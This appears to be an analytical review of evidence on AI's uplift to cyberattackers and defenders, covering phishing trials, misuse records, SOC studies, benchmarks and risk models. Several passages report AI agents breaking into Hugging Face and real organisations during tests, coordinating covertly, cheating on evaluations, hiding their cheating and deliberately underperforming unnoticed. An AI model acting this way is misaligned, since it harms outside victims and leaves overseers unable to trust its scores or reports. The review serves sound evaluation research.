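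Most participants didn't realise during the week that one partner was an AI. When the researchers revealed this at the end, 20 of the 22 identified which one. They may have noticed oddities and explained them away, as victims of fraud often do. But choosing between two partners after learning that one is an AI is much easier than becoming suspicious unprompted, so this result doesn't show that people would spot such a scam in time.

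### Phone calls

Voice calls don't give people the time to think that an email does. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested "vishing", or phishing by voice, with an automated caller that the researchers built. They gave participants invented information, some of it public and some sensitive, to use during a call. Participants didn't know that the caller was an AI or what it was after. They rated how trustworthy it seemed, then learned that it was automated and rated how realistic it had been.

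This design protects participants and tests a live conversation in which the AI has to respond to whatever the person says. But participants lose nothing by giving away an invented secret. Someone who plays along in an experiment might hang up on a call about their own bank account, so the test's success rate could be well above the real one. Measuring uplift would also require human callers seeking the same information from similar participants. Voice models have changed a lot since 2024, so results from that year are a poor guide to how natural an AI caller would sound now.

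### How much the AI did alone

The phishing described as "fully automated" in these experiments still involved people, and the automation ended once a target clicked. In the 2024 study, the AI researched the volunteers, wrote the emails and sent them without human help, but people had built the tool, written its instructions and recruited the targets. At the German university, staff read every AI-written email before it went out. They removed only four as inappropriate, so the checking probably had little effect on the click rate.

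The week-long conversations tested more of what a scam involves, since the AI had to keep up a relationship and then make a request. But the researchers had written its character and an agenda for each day, and participants had agreed to keep talking, whereas many people would never answer a real scammer's first message. Interviews with insiders suggest that criminal groups give the final stage, taking the money, to their most experienced staff. The experiment replaced that stage with a request involving a free app.

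There is therefore good evidence that AI can automate the early stages of a fraud, but not that it can complete one. Some targets drop out at each later stage, just as some network attacks fail at each step, and nobody has measured how many would drop out if an AI ran the fraud.

### Comparison messages, warnings and filters

A weak comparison message can make any AI look persuasive. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a study of phishing exercises, describes an experiment without AI in which researchers sent eight versions of a fake email to 7,225 students. The version about a threat to their course registration drew clicks from 37.3%, compared with an average of 13.3% across all versions. Choosing a better subject nearly tripled the click rate, an effect as large as the headline result for AI personalisation in Germany.

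The generic email written by a person in Germany was a fairly weak comparison because it resembled messages from the university's earlier training. Similar messages had drawn clicks from 5.3% and 7.0% of staff in 2024, before the rate fell to 4.1%. Compared with the 7.0% rate, the AI's personalised emails would have been only about 1.4 times as successful, although this comparison is rough because the years and groups of staff differ. A stronger test would give people and AI the same information and the same time to choose a subject, and let each send its best message.

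People who know about a phishing study in advance may click more or less than they normally would. Warned staff may look harder for fakes, and Czybik and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who got no warning clicked more. The volunteers in the 2024 study had signed up to receive emails, so they may have been more willing to open them. This may explain why 12% clicked on the generic message when the researchers had expected less than 5%. Random assignment keeps the comparison between groups fair in both situations, but it doesn't make the click rates realistic.

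The German researchers arranged for their emails to bypass the university's spam filter, which would normally inflate the results. But when they exposed 3,949 of the emails to the university's defences, they flagged only one, so the bypass probably made little difference. In the 2024 study, emails went through ordinary filters, which blocked some of the generic messages but none of the AI's. The researchers dropped or rewrote the blocked messages. An attacker's generic emails would often never arrive, so that study may understate how much AI helps.

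Better filters could change this. Heiding and colleagues asked two models to judge how suspicious each email looked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught all 51 of the AI-written emails they had sent to volunteers, while GPT-4o caught only 15%. Claude raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 genuine emails, so its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 15%. Even a 5% rate would be a nuisance. If 1% of emails are phishing, the filter would wrongly flag about 50 genuine messages in every 1,000 emails to catch 10 fakes.

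Long conversations are harder to filter because most messages are harmless on their own. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations through three companies' moderation tools. The tools flagged some of the conversations, but only because of innocent remarks.

Security companies publish far larger numbers than any of these experiments, but they also sell protection against the threat they measure. Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* (March 2026) reported on data from Hoxhunt, a company that runs phishing simulations. AI-generated emails made up less than 5% of the attacks Hoxhunt observed for most of 2025, before a 14-fold increase late in the year. Such data can reveal a change that a one-off experiment would miss. But it is hard to tell whether AI wrote a well-written email, and the attacks a company sees depend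 on who its customers are.

Even a perfect count of AI-written phishing emails wouldn't measure uplift. If criminals switched to AI for all their writing and fooled as many people as before, the share of AI-written emails would rise to 100% while the number of victims stayed the same. The criminals might have saved a lot of work, but email filters don't collect data on how much time or money they spend.

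## Records of real use by attackers and defenders

AI companies keep logs of what people ask their models to do. When investigators connect an account to an attack, the logs can show that someone used AI in it and for which tasks. Experiments can't show how AI is used in real attacks, because their participants attack practice targets or work under supervision. Records from security teams give similar information about defenders.

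Records of real use rarely measure uplift, because they have no control group. Suppose a log shows that a criminal got a working program from a chatbot in ten minutes. Without AI, the same person might have downloaded a similar program in five minutes, spent a day writing one, or given up. The log would be the same in all three cases, so it can't show whether the chatbot wasted the person's time, saved most of a day, or made the attack possible.

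### Accounts that Anthropic banned

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators had identified the accounts. Anthropic banned others in the same period, but the study covers only those whose activity the researchers knew enough about to classify.

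They summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The resulting 13,873 observations cover all 14 of the catalogue's broad categories, from researching a target to doing damage. An account can appear in several rows of the table.

| What the account used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection or weakening defences, by any method | 84.4% |
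| Developing attack tools, mostly malicious software | 69% |
| Disguising files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use AI more to prepare an attack than to act inside a network. Part of this pattern could come from how accounts enter the records. Anthropic may ban someone who is still writing malicious software, before they use it. Attackers may also do the later work with other tools, where Anthropic can't see it. The 6.5% figure is therefore weak evidence that AI gives little help with moving through a network.

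The researchers also gave each account a risk score out of 100. Up to 35 points depend on the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 on how much the model and the way of accessing it could contribute to the harm, and up to 30 on the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

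Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more sophisticated work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Better detection could explain the whole rise only if it made higher-risk accounts about 2.5 times as likely to enter the sample, relative to lower-risk ones. That would be a large change, but Anthropic improved its detection of cyber misuse after it discovered an espionage campaign in September 2025, around the middle of the study.

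Scores could also rise if attackers sent the same requests to a more capable model, because the scores depend partly on what the model can do. Guru and colleagues sometimes treat a high score as a sign of high uplift, but a skilled attacker could score highly for using AI on work they could have done alone.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) also reports that users rated least skilled used about 16 techniques on average, and those rated most skilled used about 20. Anthropic argues that AI now lets less sophisticated people do work that used to require technical knowledge. This would be more convincing with figures for what similar people did before they had AI. The skill ratings are also uncertain because Claude assigned them based on users' requests and tool use, and could have rated an expert who gave the model simple tasks as a beginner.

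### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

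According to Anthropic, AI did 80 to 90% of the "tactical work", such as looking for weaknesses, breaking in and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets, built the software that directed Claude, and approved the most important moves, including when to start an attack and what data to take. In a summary on its website, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. It also describes the 80 to 90% there as a share of the whole campaign, a broader claim than the one in the full report.

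Anthropic inferred the share of the work from the number and pace of requests and from patterns of activity. It could see only the group's use of Claude, so it couldn't directly observe how long people spent planning, building their software or checking results elsewhere.

The share of work done by AI also depends on how work is measured. In one example from the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. AI accounted for about 95–97% of the working time in these examples but made none of the decisions to go ahead.

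Even an accurate figure for AI's share of the work wouldn't show how much labour the group saved. Suppose an intrusion would take a team 100 hours without AI. If AI takes over 80 of those hours, the team works for only 20. But AI might instead do the equivalent of 400 hours of extra searches, while the team still works for 100 hours directing it and checking its results. AI's share is 80% in both cases, but the team saves no time in the second.

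Checking Claude's work was a burden in this campaign because it often overstated what it had found and occasionally invented results, such as login details that didn't work. The group also relied mostly on standard open-source hacking tools, which automate much repetitive work without AI. A fair baseline would be the same group using those tools without a language model.

Outside experts mainly objected that they couldn't check Anthropic's account. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that other organisations can use to check whether the same group has attacked them. He also notes that only a few attacks succeeded. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security specialist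 who complained that Anthropic had not named the group's tools or explained how defenders could recognise an AI agent.

Others doubted that AI had worked so independently, or questioned Anthropic's motives. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes one researcher who called the disclosure "a marketing stunt" and another who doubted that the attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. He wasn't a neutral critic, because Meta had released such models.

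The public can't verify the campaign, as critics say, but that is only weak evidence that it didn't happen. Anthropic says it informed the authorities and, where appropriate, the affected organisations, so some of them may have been able to check parts of the account privately. Its logs are also direct evidence of what the group asked Claude to do. The 80–90% figure is less reliable than the basic story because it depends on Anthropic's judgement about work it couldn't see.

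Other evidence makes the story more plausible. The Stack notes that the security firm Volexity had already reported, with indicators, on another group believed to be linked to China, and concluded with high confidence that the group used language models. By late 2026, models were also taking over AISI's simulated networks without human help. Neither fact shows how much of the work Claude did in 2025.

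### Agents that reached live systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It found that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

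The Hugging Face breach is strong evidence that agents can break into live systems as well as simulated ones. It doesn't show whether AI makes human attackers more capable, because nobody was using the agents to attack the company.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during one of its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action" by agents against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters.

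### Whose activity the records miss

An AI company can see only its own users. Someone who runs an open-weight model privately won't appear in any AI developer's logs. If bans drove attackers from Claude to such models, Anthropic would record less misuse even as attackers used AI more.

The people a company catches may also be less skilled than those it misses. If 900 unskilled attackers and 100 skilled ones used a model, and the company caught half of the unskilled ones but only a tenth of the skilled ones, it would ban 460 people, of whom 10 were skilled. Skilled people would make up 10% of the attackers but only about 2% of the records. The records could also be biased the other way, because investigators may spend more time on serious cases and so know more about them. Anthropic's choice of accounts with enough detail could have favoured such cases.

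Companies then choose which cases to publish. A dramatic case can demonstrate the skill of a company's investigators or support its views on regulation, but it can also embarrass the company. Routine misuse and failed attacks make less interesting reports. The number of published cases is therefore a poor measure of how common AI-assisted attacks are. Public counts of exploited flaws don't provide a better one, because they generally don't record whether the attackers used AI.

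Defenders' records have similar gaps. A security team whose AI tool worked poorly has little reason to invite researchers to study it, and the analysts who volunteer for a study may be more enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues.

### Studies of security operations centres

Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC) monitor an organisation's computers for signs of intrusion and sort through large numbers of alerts, most of them harmless. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied how 45 analysts at the security company eSentire used GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The study was part of a research programme at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

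The analysts asked 3,090 questions. About 31% were about computer commands, usually what a command did. Another 22% involved writing or editing text, and 11% were about code. Analysts asked for a direct verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of questions. Singh and colleagues see this as a sign that analysts preferred to make such decisions themselves, which is plausible. Another possible reason is that GPT-4 would often have lacked the information to reach a good verdict, because it had no access to eSentire's internal systems and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data.

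Use grew from fewer than 10 questions a day in the first few months to over 30 in early 2024, although one analyst asked about 600 of the questions and 34 of the 45 analysts used the model little. Singh and colleagues measured only use and had no data on whether analysts worked faster or more accurately. In a CSIRO (2025) news release, one of the researchers said that this kind of collaboration "frees up time for higher-value tasks", but the study didn't test that.

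*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring time saved. Two of the researchers worked as analysts at a university's security operations centre and built an AI agent that gathered evidence about an alert and drafted a report. Other analysts could choose whether to use it. Between April and July 2026, six of them used it on 108 alerts, and three people handled 100 of those.

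The system recorded the time from loading an alert into the agent to closing it. Nobody had timed the work without AI, so the researchers used estimates that the analysts had given before they got access:

| Analyst | Alerts | Median time with AI | Own estimate without AI | Implied change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes | 1–50% less time |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes for a usual alert | 49% less time |
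| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20–30 if complex | Between 158% more and 31% less |

Banstola and colleagues estimate a time saving of 30–50%, based partly on all three analysts later saying that the agent saved them time. The recorded times include interruptions, which makes the agent look slower than it was. But analysts chose which alerts to give it and may have picked easy ones, which would make it look faster. The estimate is reasonable for these three people, but a proper measurement would require timing similar alerts with and without the agent.

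The study also suggests that AI helps more when people can easily check its results. In the first four weeks, analysts used the agent on only three alerts, because they didn't trust its written summaries of evidence even when these were correct. The researchers then added screenshots of the original sources. In the last four weeks of the study, analysts used the agent on 48% of the centre's alerts. They reused at least some of its text in 91% of their reports but agreed with its verdict on only 67% of alerts.

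Microsoft has published two studies of live security operations. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) linked adopting generative AI tools to a 30% shorter average time to resolve security incidents. *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025) found improvements in four other measures, including the time taken to classify alerts about possible data leaks. The researchers acknowledge that neither study establishes that AI caused the improvements. Organisations that adopt AI tools may also be hiring more staff or replacing old systems.

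A randomised trial can rule out such explanations. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious, with 167 professional analysts as participants. Those who saw the agent's verdicts took about 51 seconds per email and the control group took 57, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Microsoft's headline result is much larger, at up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails found per minute of analyst time. This figure assumes that analysts never look at emails the agent has cleared and that the agent makes no mistakes. With a less accurate agent and a higher share of malicious emails, the ratio falls to 3.1. Most of the time saved comes from skipping the emails the agent clears, so the benefit depends on how many of those are malicious. Human review did not reliably catch these mistakes.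 When the agent wrongly called a malicious email safe, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) is a qualitative study of 25 people who work in security operations. Most of them valued language models for repetitive tasks such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks. The study collected opinions and didn't measure time.

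### The UK government's trial

For a month in 2026, teams from nine British government organisations used leading AI models to look for flaws in the government's public code. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings, including critical weaknesses that could have exposed data or let an outsider run code. The organisations fixed all the critical ones and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

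The models cost £13,000 to use, or about £32 per finding. That excludes the cost of the staff who built the tools, checked the findings and fixed the flaws. The government published no figures for staff time, so the trial can't show whether AI saved any.

The trial also had no comparison group working without AI. Some of the 407 weaknesses were already known, and other protections covered them. One team ran conventional scanning tools first and gave the results to a model, so the scanners alone might have found some of the flaws that team reported. To measure how much AI helped, the government could have given similar code to teams with only conventional tools and counted how many new, confirmed flaws each group found for the same amount of work.

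The organisers concluded that how teams structured the work mattered more than which model they used. The teams designed their own methods, so the trial can't cleanly separate the effects of the method, the model and the people. In a test on its own cloud systems, AISI similarly found that methods involving more human effort gave clearer and more useful results.

Checking was again a bottleneck, because the agents reported possible flaws far faster than people could confirm them. For example, if a model reports 100 possible flaws, only 10 are real, and each report takes half an hour to check, a team spends 50 hours confirming 10 flaws. Halving the false alarms would save 22.5 hours, even if the model found no more real flaws. The government has announced a second phase that will include more departments and private code. Recording staff hours in that phase would give it a much better idea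 of how much the models help defenders.

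## Why bounded tasks give the strongest public evidence, and what they leave out

Records of real use come closest to actual harm but can't show how much difference AI made. Bounded tasks have the opposite weakness. They measure what a model can do under known conditions, on targets that belong to no real victim. The case for relying on them anyway has five premises:

1. Testers can agree in advance on what counts as success.
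2. They can repeat a task as often as they like.
3. People can do the same task against the clock, which gives a human baseline.
4. Models released years apart can attempt the same task.
5. Testers can publish a score without revealing how to carry out an attack.

If all five premises hold, outsiders can compare results and follow a trend from one model to the next better than they can with any other kind of public evidence. In practice, each premise holds only partly.

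### The success check

In the tests that Rodriguez and colleagues ran for Google DeepMind, the flag was a random string that a model couldn't guess. An attempt succeeded if the string appeared anywhere in the model's commands or output, so the tests didn't need expert graders, unlike the penetration-testing study.

A model can also capture a flag by cheating, and NIST distinguishes two ways this happens. In "solution contamination", the model finds information that gives the answer away, such as an online walkthrough. In "grader gaming", it takes advantage of a gap in the automatic scoring, for instance by crashing a server when the task was to exploit a particular flaw.

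AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat in some runs. AISI examined 475 runs per model, and the share with a cheating attempt ranged from 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4), according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The true rates could be higher, because the AI monitor AISI used to search the records may have missed some cases.

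Suppose a model scores 60% and tries to cheat in 12.6% of runs, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt worked, and the model would otherwise have failed those runs, its score without cheating would be 47.4%. An error that large could reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores. But it couldn't explain the rise in the success rate on AISI's expert-level tasks, from zero before April 2025 to about 70% a year later.

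AISI reviews the records of its published tests by hand and knows of no successful cheating that affected the results. It can't rely on asking the models instead, because they didn't reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Confirming that a success is real therefore takes human work beyond automatic scoring. In one task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. If it had found a flag there, an automatic check would have recorded a success.

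A low score can also understate a model's ability if the model underperforms on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without the monitors noticing. This isn't evidence that it does so unprompted.

### Repeating tasks and comparing models

Rodriguez and colleagues recorded 1,270 attempts at 50 challenges, about 25 per challenge. A trial with people can't repeat challenges this way, because someone who has solved a puzzle can't attempt it afresh. Repeating a task can also be very cheap. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved a difficult reverse-engineering challenge from AISI's set in under 11 minutes, for $1.73.

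Reusing tasks also lets researchers measure rapid changes. OpenAI reported that its models' success rate on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. A trial with human participants might not have finished recruiting in those three months.

But scores on a public task become less trustworthy the longer it stays in use. Lee, Bae and Yun (*CTFusion*, 2026) gave an existing agent web search tools and confirmed that reused challenges are open to both contamination and cheating. NIST found agents retrieving flags for Cybench challenges from the web. Lee and colleagues propose testing agents in live competitions, where the challenges are new.

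New challenges reduce the risk of leaked answers but make it harder to compare results over time. AISI's private, reused tasks largely avoid both problems, but outsiders have to trust that the tasks are well made. Even a private set becomes less useful as models get close to solving all of its tasks.

### Timed people and published scores

Bounded tasks make human baselines possible, but many tests don't include them. Even Cybench's baseline records only the fastest team's time. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) points out that the fastest team isn't an average one, and that a task can take a long time because it is tedious rather than difficult.

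They also used BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. It had no reliable measure of difficulty, so they had a language model rank the tasks in four ways and combined the rankings. A cybersecurity expert checked the order of some of the tasks. The combined ranking may be good enough for ordering tasks by difficulty, but it can't show how much time a model would save anyone. Of the five premises, the one about timing people on the tasks is probably met least often.

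The premise about safe publication is better supported. A full account of a new attack might give attackers something to copy, but a success rate does not. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them. OpenAI only outlines these attacks and omits the number of attempts and the cost, so nobody can compare them with another model's results. The model's 39% score on 20 recent browser flaws is less dramatic but much easier to compare.

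### A score is not a measure of harm

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) accept that tests measure ability but argue that ability is not the same as risk. A risk assessment normally identifies a danger and estimates how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. Choosing a task to test identifies the danger, and a model's score helps estimate the frequency. The rest of the assessment depends on whether attackers adopt the model and whom they attack with it.

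Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect attackers to adopt AI when it cuts costs, lets them reach many more targets, requires little expertise or helps them avoid defences. AI-written phishing seems to meet all four conditions. Yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT appeared. An industry group saw attacks fall suddenly after March 2023 and attributed this to the closure of a service that gave away web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing emails probably wasn't what limited phishing.

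Researchers who test whether AI can write more convincing scam emails may be testing the wrong skill. The security researcher Cormac Herley has argued that some scammers make their emails obviously suspicious on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a model that writes more convincing emails wouldn't help those scammers.

The phishing figures only weakly support the wider argument. Models in 2023 were much less capable, and adoption may have been gradual, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge. Free web addresses could also have been one bottleneck among several. And AI could have reduced criminals' work without changing the number of reports.

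Since early 2025, investigators have documented attackers using AI in real intrusions, so AI's cyber abilities matter outside the laboratory. But a benchmark score still can't show how many attackers will use a model or how much damage they will do, which makes it better evidence of what defenders should prepare for than of how much harm to expect.

### The case for randomised trials

A test without people can't directly measure how much AI helps people, so researchers who care most about this uplift have good reason to prefer randomised trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* argues that decisions about releasing models and setting safety limits need evidence of cause and effect. Random assignment provides that evidence, but researchers who have only a model's score must guess how a person would use the model.

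The main counterargument is that trials become outdated within months. This happened to RAND's trial, since Sperisen and colleagues found that newer agents could solve every challenge from it.

Scores for individual models age just as quickly, but testers can rerun a bounded task on a new model within days. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a trial is "not a static benchmark that you can just rerun", because a new model would require new participants. Another interviewee suggested that a novice who gained little from AI at first might gain much more after six months of learning to use it. Safety decisions often depend on what people will be able to do a few years after a model's release, which a trial on launch day can't measure.

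Researchers also can't recruit the attackers they most want to study, so they use students and security professionals, who have different motives and less to lose. A trial can test only a few routes to a goal, and finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on others. Bounded tasks also cover only some routes, but adding more tasks is cheaper than running another trial.

The table compares the main kinds of evidence. "Realism" means how closely the test resembles a real attack.

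| Kind of evidence | Repeatability | Human baseline | Realism | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short puzzles | High and cheap | Expert times, often estimated | Low | Testers can rerun them until models saturate them |
| Known vulnerabilities | High | Rarely timed | Medium: real software, but chosen flaws | Answers may enter training data |
| Cyber ranges | Medium: long runs, few ranges | Mostly estimates | Medium: many steps, but no active defenders so far | Testers can rerun them until models saturate them |
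| Randomised trials | Low: need new participants | Control group | Medium: real people, practice targets | Within months, as models and users change |
| Competitions | Low: challenges change | Many players, but no random assignment | Medium: real pressure, artificial targets | Within months |
| Phishing experiments | Low: need new recipients | Human-written messages, in the better studies | High for clicks, low for money lost | Within months for models, more slowly for people |
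| Records of real use | None | None | High | New cases appear continually, often after a delay |

Bounded tasks are the strongest public evidence in the sense that they make up most of the public record and are better than randomised trials for tracking what AI can do from month to month. A good randomised trial is better evidence of how a particular model affects a particular group of people.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend using both benchmarks and trials. Developers would watch benchmark scores for early warnings and run trials on the most dangerous scenarios. Researchers would build public tools that predict uplift from benchmark results, and correct them with the results of each new trial. The plan is sensible, but only a few cyber trials have been run so far, so there would be little data for building such tools.

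Companies could add some evidence cheaply by releasing models in stages. If some security teams got access before others for reasons unrelated to their skill, researchers could compare the two groups, as one of Paskov's interviewees suggested. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber abilities, but testers selected for their expertise would make a poor comparison with everyone else. Staged release also can't be used to study criminals.

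### From one task to a whole operation

Even an accurately measured speed-up on one task can make little difference to a whole operation. Suppose an operation takes 100 hours, and one step accounts for 20 of them. If AI makes that step ten times faster, the step takes 2 hours and the whole operation takes 82, so the operation is only about 1.22 times faster.

In general, if a step takes up a share f of the total time and AI makes it s times faster:

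- Speed-up of the whole operation = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law. The table applies it to steps of different sizes.

| Share of total time | Whole operation if AI makes the step 10 times faster | Whole operation if AI makes the step instant |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 times faster | 1.25 times faster |
| 50% | 1.82 times faster | 2 times faster |
| 80% | 3.57 times faster | 5 times faster |
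| 95% | 6.90 times faster | 20 times faster |

If AI speeds up only a fifth of the work, even finishing that fifth instantly would make the whole operation only 1.25 times faster. Checking the AI's work reduces the gain further. With 10 hours of checking, the operation in the example would take 92 hours and be only 1.09 times faster.

The formula assumes that the same people could have completed the operation without AI. It fails when AI does a step that some people couldn't do themselves. For example, if 1,000 people want to carry out an attack but only 50 can write the exploit it needs, an AI that writes the exploit saves those 50 people 18 hours each. It also makes the attack possible for the other 950, so the number of potential attackers could grow 20-fold even though the attack becomes only 1.22 times faster.

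The increase could be much smaller if people then get stuck at another step. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 could turn stolen data into money, including all 50 who can already write the exploit without AI. AI would then only double the number of people who could profit from the attack, from 50 to 100. A test of exploit writing alone can't show which of these cases applies.

The formula also doesn't apply to the chance of success. If an attack has five independent steps and each succeeds half the time, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. An AI that makes one step certain to succeed doubles this to about 6%, even if that step takes only five minutes.

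The formula also doesn't measure how many operations one person can run at once. Suppose the other 80 hours in the first example are spent waiting for victims to reply. The attacker's own work falls from 20 hours to 2, so the same person could run ten times as many operations, although each still takes 82 hours from start to finish. To judge AI's effect, researchers therefore need to know what limits an operation, which could be skill, labour, elapsed time or the risk of getting caught.

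### Google DeepMind's attack-chain costs

Rodriguez and colleagues tried to find those limits. They argue that the main danger is a sharp fall in the cost of stages that used to be expensive, slow or "even insurmountable" for less skilled attackers. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a representative "basket" of attacks, as economists choose a basket of goods to measure inflation.
2. Find the bottlenecks in each attack by considering the time, effort and knowledge each stage requires, and how hard it is to repeat on many targets.
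3. Build tests of whether AI can reduce those costs.
4. Combine the results into a "cost differential score" for each model.

To build the basket, the researchers used records that included more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. They chose seven typical attack chains, including phishing and zero-day attacks. Outside organisations then helped them create 50 challenges. Because the challenges were new, their answers were less likely to be in a model's training data.

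An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, allowed 30 commands per attempt, solved 12 of the 50 challenges at least once and succeeded in 16% of all attempts. It solved both trivial challenges, 6 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and, according to the main results, none of the 12 hard ones. But the paper's list of successes includes one hard challenge, which the model completed in 10% of attempts.

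Success also varied with the skill the challenges tested:

| Skill | Challenges solved |
|---|---|
| Operational security, such as avoiding detection | 40% |
| Developing malicious software | 30% |
| Gathering information about a target | 11% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6% |

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the model couldn't carry out a whole attack or significantly help with a high-impact one. They argue that evaluators had paid too little attention to evasion. But they suggest that the model did better at operational security partly because those challenges usually needed fewer exact commands. The 40% may therefore reflect task length as much as the model's skill at hiding.

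The weakest assumption is that success rates can stand in for costs. The researchers describe how to measure time saved against a human baseline, but publish neither those times nor an overall cost score. Their map of where attacks could become cheaper relies on judgement as well as the test results. A 40% success rate doesn't mean a 40% lower cost, because the saving depends on what happens after a failure. An attacker who can retry for a dollar might save nearly the whole cost, but might save nothing if the first failure alerts the target.

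The ranking of skills can also change. In Irregular's 2026 tests, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect average score on short network attacks and exploitation challenges, but only about 50% on evasion. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of challenges differ, but it suggests that a breakdown of costs from early 2025 is a poor guide to where AI helps most now. The framework's more lasting contribution is its method of finding a bottleneck and then building a test for it.

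### Nine risk models

Murray and colleagues went a step further and estimated harm in dollars. They built models of nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies four factors:

- Expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 attackers make 10 attempts each a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $50 million a year. If AI raises the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the success rate by 20% each (so that 6% of attempts succeed), and the damage per success by 10%, the expected harm rises to about $95 million. A test of any single factor would miss this near doubling.

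The researchers first estimated each factor for a world with little or no useful AI, using past incidents and expert review. They then linked the factors to the hardest tasks a model could complete on Cybench or BountyBench. For ransomware attacks on small companies, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI at each level of ability would change each factor, then discussed and revised their estimates.

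Each expert made about 50 estimates per round, which was a lot of work. For the other eight models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and a human expert looked for implausible answers. The researchers then ran Monte Carlo simulations, which draw many random combinations from the estimated ranges to show how uncertain the total is.

With the best AI of late 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose further when the simulated AI could do all the selected benchmark tasks. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios. AI also didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

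The link between benchmark scores and harm is the weakest part of the study, because no data exist to check it. The largest increase with late-2025 AI was in phishing by amateurs, but neither benchmark tests social engineering. That result therefore comes mostly from the simulated experts' general beliefs about AI and phishing, and hardly at all from the test scores.

The simulated experts were also only partly reliable. In the one scenario where the researchers could compare them with people, their probability estimates were within 6% of the people's on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies its factors, simulated and human estimates of the total increase could differ by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI, which makes little sense when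 that AI can do everything the weaker one can.

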